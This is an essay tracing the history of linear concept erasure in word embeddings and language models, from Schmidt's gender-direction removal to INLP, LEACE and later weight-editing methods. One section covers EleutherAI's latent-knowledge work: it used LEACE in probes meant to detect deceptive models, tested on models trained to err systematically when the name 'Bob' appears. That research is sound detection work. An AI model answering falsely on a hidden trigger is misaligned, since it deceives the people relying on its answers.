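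Schmidt also looked for what he called gendered synonyms, pairs of words from opposite sides of the gender axis that become each other's nearest neighbors once gender is removed. He found 377 pairs. Many were obvious, such as "uncle" and "aunt". Others included "genius" and "goddess", "surgeon" and "nurse", and "philosophy" and "sociology".

The procedure removed two directions in turn, but they are not perpendicular, so removing the second can restore some of the first. Suppose he − she points along (1, 0) and man − woman along (0.6, 0.8). The word vector (0, 1) has no component along he − she, so the first step leaves it unchanged. The second step turns it into (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component of −0.48 along he − she. INLP, a later method, provably avoids this because each new classifier's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.

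Schmidt wanted to know what the relations between words would look like "if patterns that map onto gender did not exist", not to make a decision fairer. His question is closer to amnesic probing, which compares a model's behaviour with and without a concept, than to Bolukbasi and colleagues' concern about a search engine. He suggested practical uses, such as a bias detector or a "genderless autocorrect", only as afterthoughts.

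Schmidt's post is good evidence that the operation did not need fairness research. Anyone curious about gender who knew that differences between word vectors have meanings could have thought of it. But Schmidt judged the result by reading lists of neighbours, and he had no reason to train a classifier on the edited vectors to check whether gender was still there. The tests that drove the later methods came from people who worried about the consequences of gender information remaining in the vectors.

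There is no sign that Schmidt influenced the 2016 method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who describe his work as independent. In *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016), Schmidt called their algorithm similar to his own "but better".

His second post is mostly about a rival view. Researchers at Princeton and Bath had found that word embeddings reproduce the associations that psychologists measure in people. They argued that bias and meaning cannot be separated, so debiasing an embedding necessarily harms its meaning. These researchers, who doubted that debiasing was a good idea, also introduced WEAT, the word-association test that is one of the standard measures of successful debiasing.

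Schmidt thought this view excused engineers too easily. He wrote that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a job-recommendation engine should be debiased. He also read the argument more charitably, as advice to debias vectors when using them rather than when publishing them. INLP's procedure for classifiers fits that advice, since it trains a network for a particular task and then applies the eraser to that network.

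### Three groups with nearly the same answer

With suitable settings, SAL, mean projection and fair PCA all produced linearly guarded vectors before LEACE did, and *LEACE* names them as the closest earlier work. The R-LACE paper describes SAL as concurrent work.

When several groups reach almost the same method within about a year, probably none of them was indispensable. If EleutherAI had not worked on the problem, researchers would still have had a quick way to make the class means equal, but not the proof that this prevents every linear predictor from recovering the concept under a convex loss. They would also have lacked the formula for the smallest such edit, which did much less harm than SAL in the scrubbing experiments.

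The groups behind SAL, mean projection and fair PCA all described their task in the terms of fairness research, and none of the three methods came from mechanistic interpretability. SAL's title includes the phrase "guarded attribute information", mean projection's includes "protected attributes" and fair PCA's includes "fair representation learning". Some of the researchers behind mean projection had previously published on classification and projection at a conference on the mathematical foundations of computer science, so not all of them started out in fairness. Two of the three groups tested their methods on the same gender-biased GloVe words that Ravfogel and colleagues had used.

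This is the best argument that fairness research mattered to the later methods and not only to the first. Fairness research had defined a problem clearly enough, and supplied good enough data, for separate groups to solve it at about the same time. But the shared terms and data may partly reflect INLP's success, since researchers who want to improve on a method usually adopt its benchmarks, whether or not they care about fairness.

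### EleutherAI's other project

EleutherAI also had a use for erasure beyond gender and parts of speech. Its page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a problem that Paul Christiano and his organisation ARC posed. People who train an AI system may have no reliable way to find out what it knows, particularly if it knows things that they do not. According to the page, the problem seems to capture "a core difficulty in alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

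In spring 2023, the year in which LEACE appeared, a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to improve on an existing method for this problem, contrast-consistent search (CCS), by Burns and colleagues. CCS takes a statement and its negation, collects the model's vectors for both and trains a linear probe to give each a probability of being true. The training needs no labels. If p⁺ is the probability for the statement and p⁻ the probability for its negation, the probe minimises

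(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

However, a probe can make both terms of the objective zero without learning anything about truth, by giving every statement a probability of 1 and every negation a probability of 0. To do this, it only has to distinguish statements from negations. EleutherAI's method, VINC-S, replaced this objective with a calculation from covariances, but it still had to deal with information about the form of the text. EleutherAI used LEACE to erase information about which member of the pair a vector came from and which of several paraphrases the text used. After that, a linear probe has to give statements and negations the same average score, at least on the data used for fitting, so it can't completely separate the two groups there.

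The team wanted truthful answers from models because it hoped to detect deceptive models "before they get out of hand". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many mechanistic interpretability researchers entered the field because they feared what language models might do. The team's motive is much closer to theirs than to concerns about fairness in hiring and loan approval.

EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The team tested its probes on models trained to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". It trained the probes on easier questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". The best versions of VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648, averaged over all layers. A probe that used only the difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements reached 0.63.

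The post describes LEACE only as one component of this project and doesn't say where the idea came from, so although the dates fit, it doesn't establish that LEACE was invented for the project. The abstract and introduction of *LEACE* give fairness and interpretability as reasons for erasing concepts, and concern about deceptive AI plays no part in its experiments. It is safer to conclude that EleutherAI had a use for the method in alignment research at about the time it developed it, which may help explain why it put effort into the problem.

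### What researchers have done with erasure since

Since 2023, researchers have kept using linear erasers on representations, for example to protect medical data, to steer models and to test explanations of model behaviour. Others have tried to extend the guarantee to nonlinear classifiers or to preserve information about a related task. In these projects, as in the original ones, somebody supplies labels and then edits vectors.

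A second group of researchers uses "concept erasure" to mean making a language model forget a subject. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) use the model itself as a classifier to judge whether a text involves the unwanted concept. They then make small changes to the model's weights, confined to a few directions, so that it is less likely to generate such text.

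The method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) also changes the weights, to remove sensitive information or copyrighted content. It breaks down the vectors in some of the model's layers into interpretable features, picks out those associated with the concept, and edits the corresponding directions in the parameters.

This work draws much more clearly on mechanistic interpretability, because its erasure methods depend on splitting a network's internals into interpretable features, which is central to that programme. But its goal, making a model unable to provide information about a subject such as Harry Potter, has little to do with linear guardedness, which is meant to prevent a classifier from using a set of vectors to sort people into groups. Success at one task is no evidence of success at the other, so these papers are poor evidence about the origins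 of INLP or LEACE, even though both kinds of work are called erasure.

d_model's *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents* reports that language-model agents asked to invent new erasers found some that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes, with edits that were "just as surgical". This is the group's own result, and LEACE was never meant to defeat nonlinear probes, so a fairer test would compare the new erasers with methods that were. The post also says that erasure is "not an interpretability task directly", but that practising it makes agents better at interpretability. Even people who work on erasure for the sake of interpretability may therefore regard it as a related but separate skill.

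Meanwhile, humanities scholars have returned to gender, the subject in which Schmidt found the method. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, draws on queer studies to criticise methods that use word vectors to detect and reduce gender bias. She argues that these methods depend on a "binary thinking" that goes deeper than dividing people into men and women, and that this thinking limits how well the methods work.

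Some of the binary character of linear erasure comes from the data rather than the mathematics. LEACE accepts any number of classes, but the biographies have only two gender labels, and a he–she axis has only two ends. More labels would probably not answer Calado's objection, because somebody would still have to assign each example to a fixed category before an eraser could remove anything. Schmidt noticed part of this problem in 2015. After removing the gender binary from his professor reviews, he remarked that working along such an axis makes gender differences look like a zero-sum game, and he looked for words that had no counterpart on the other side.
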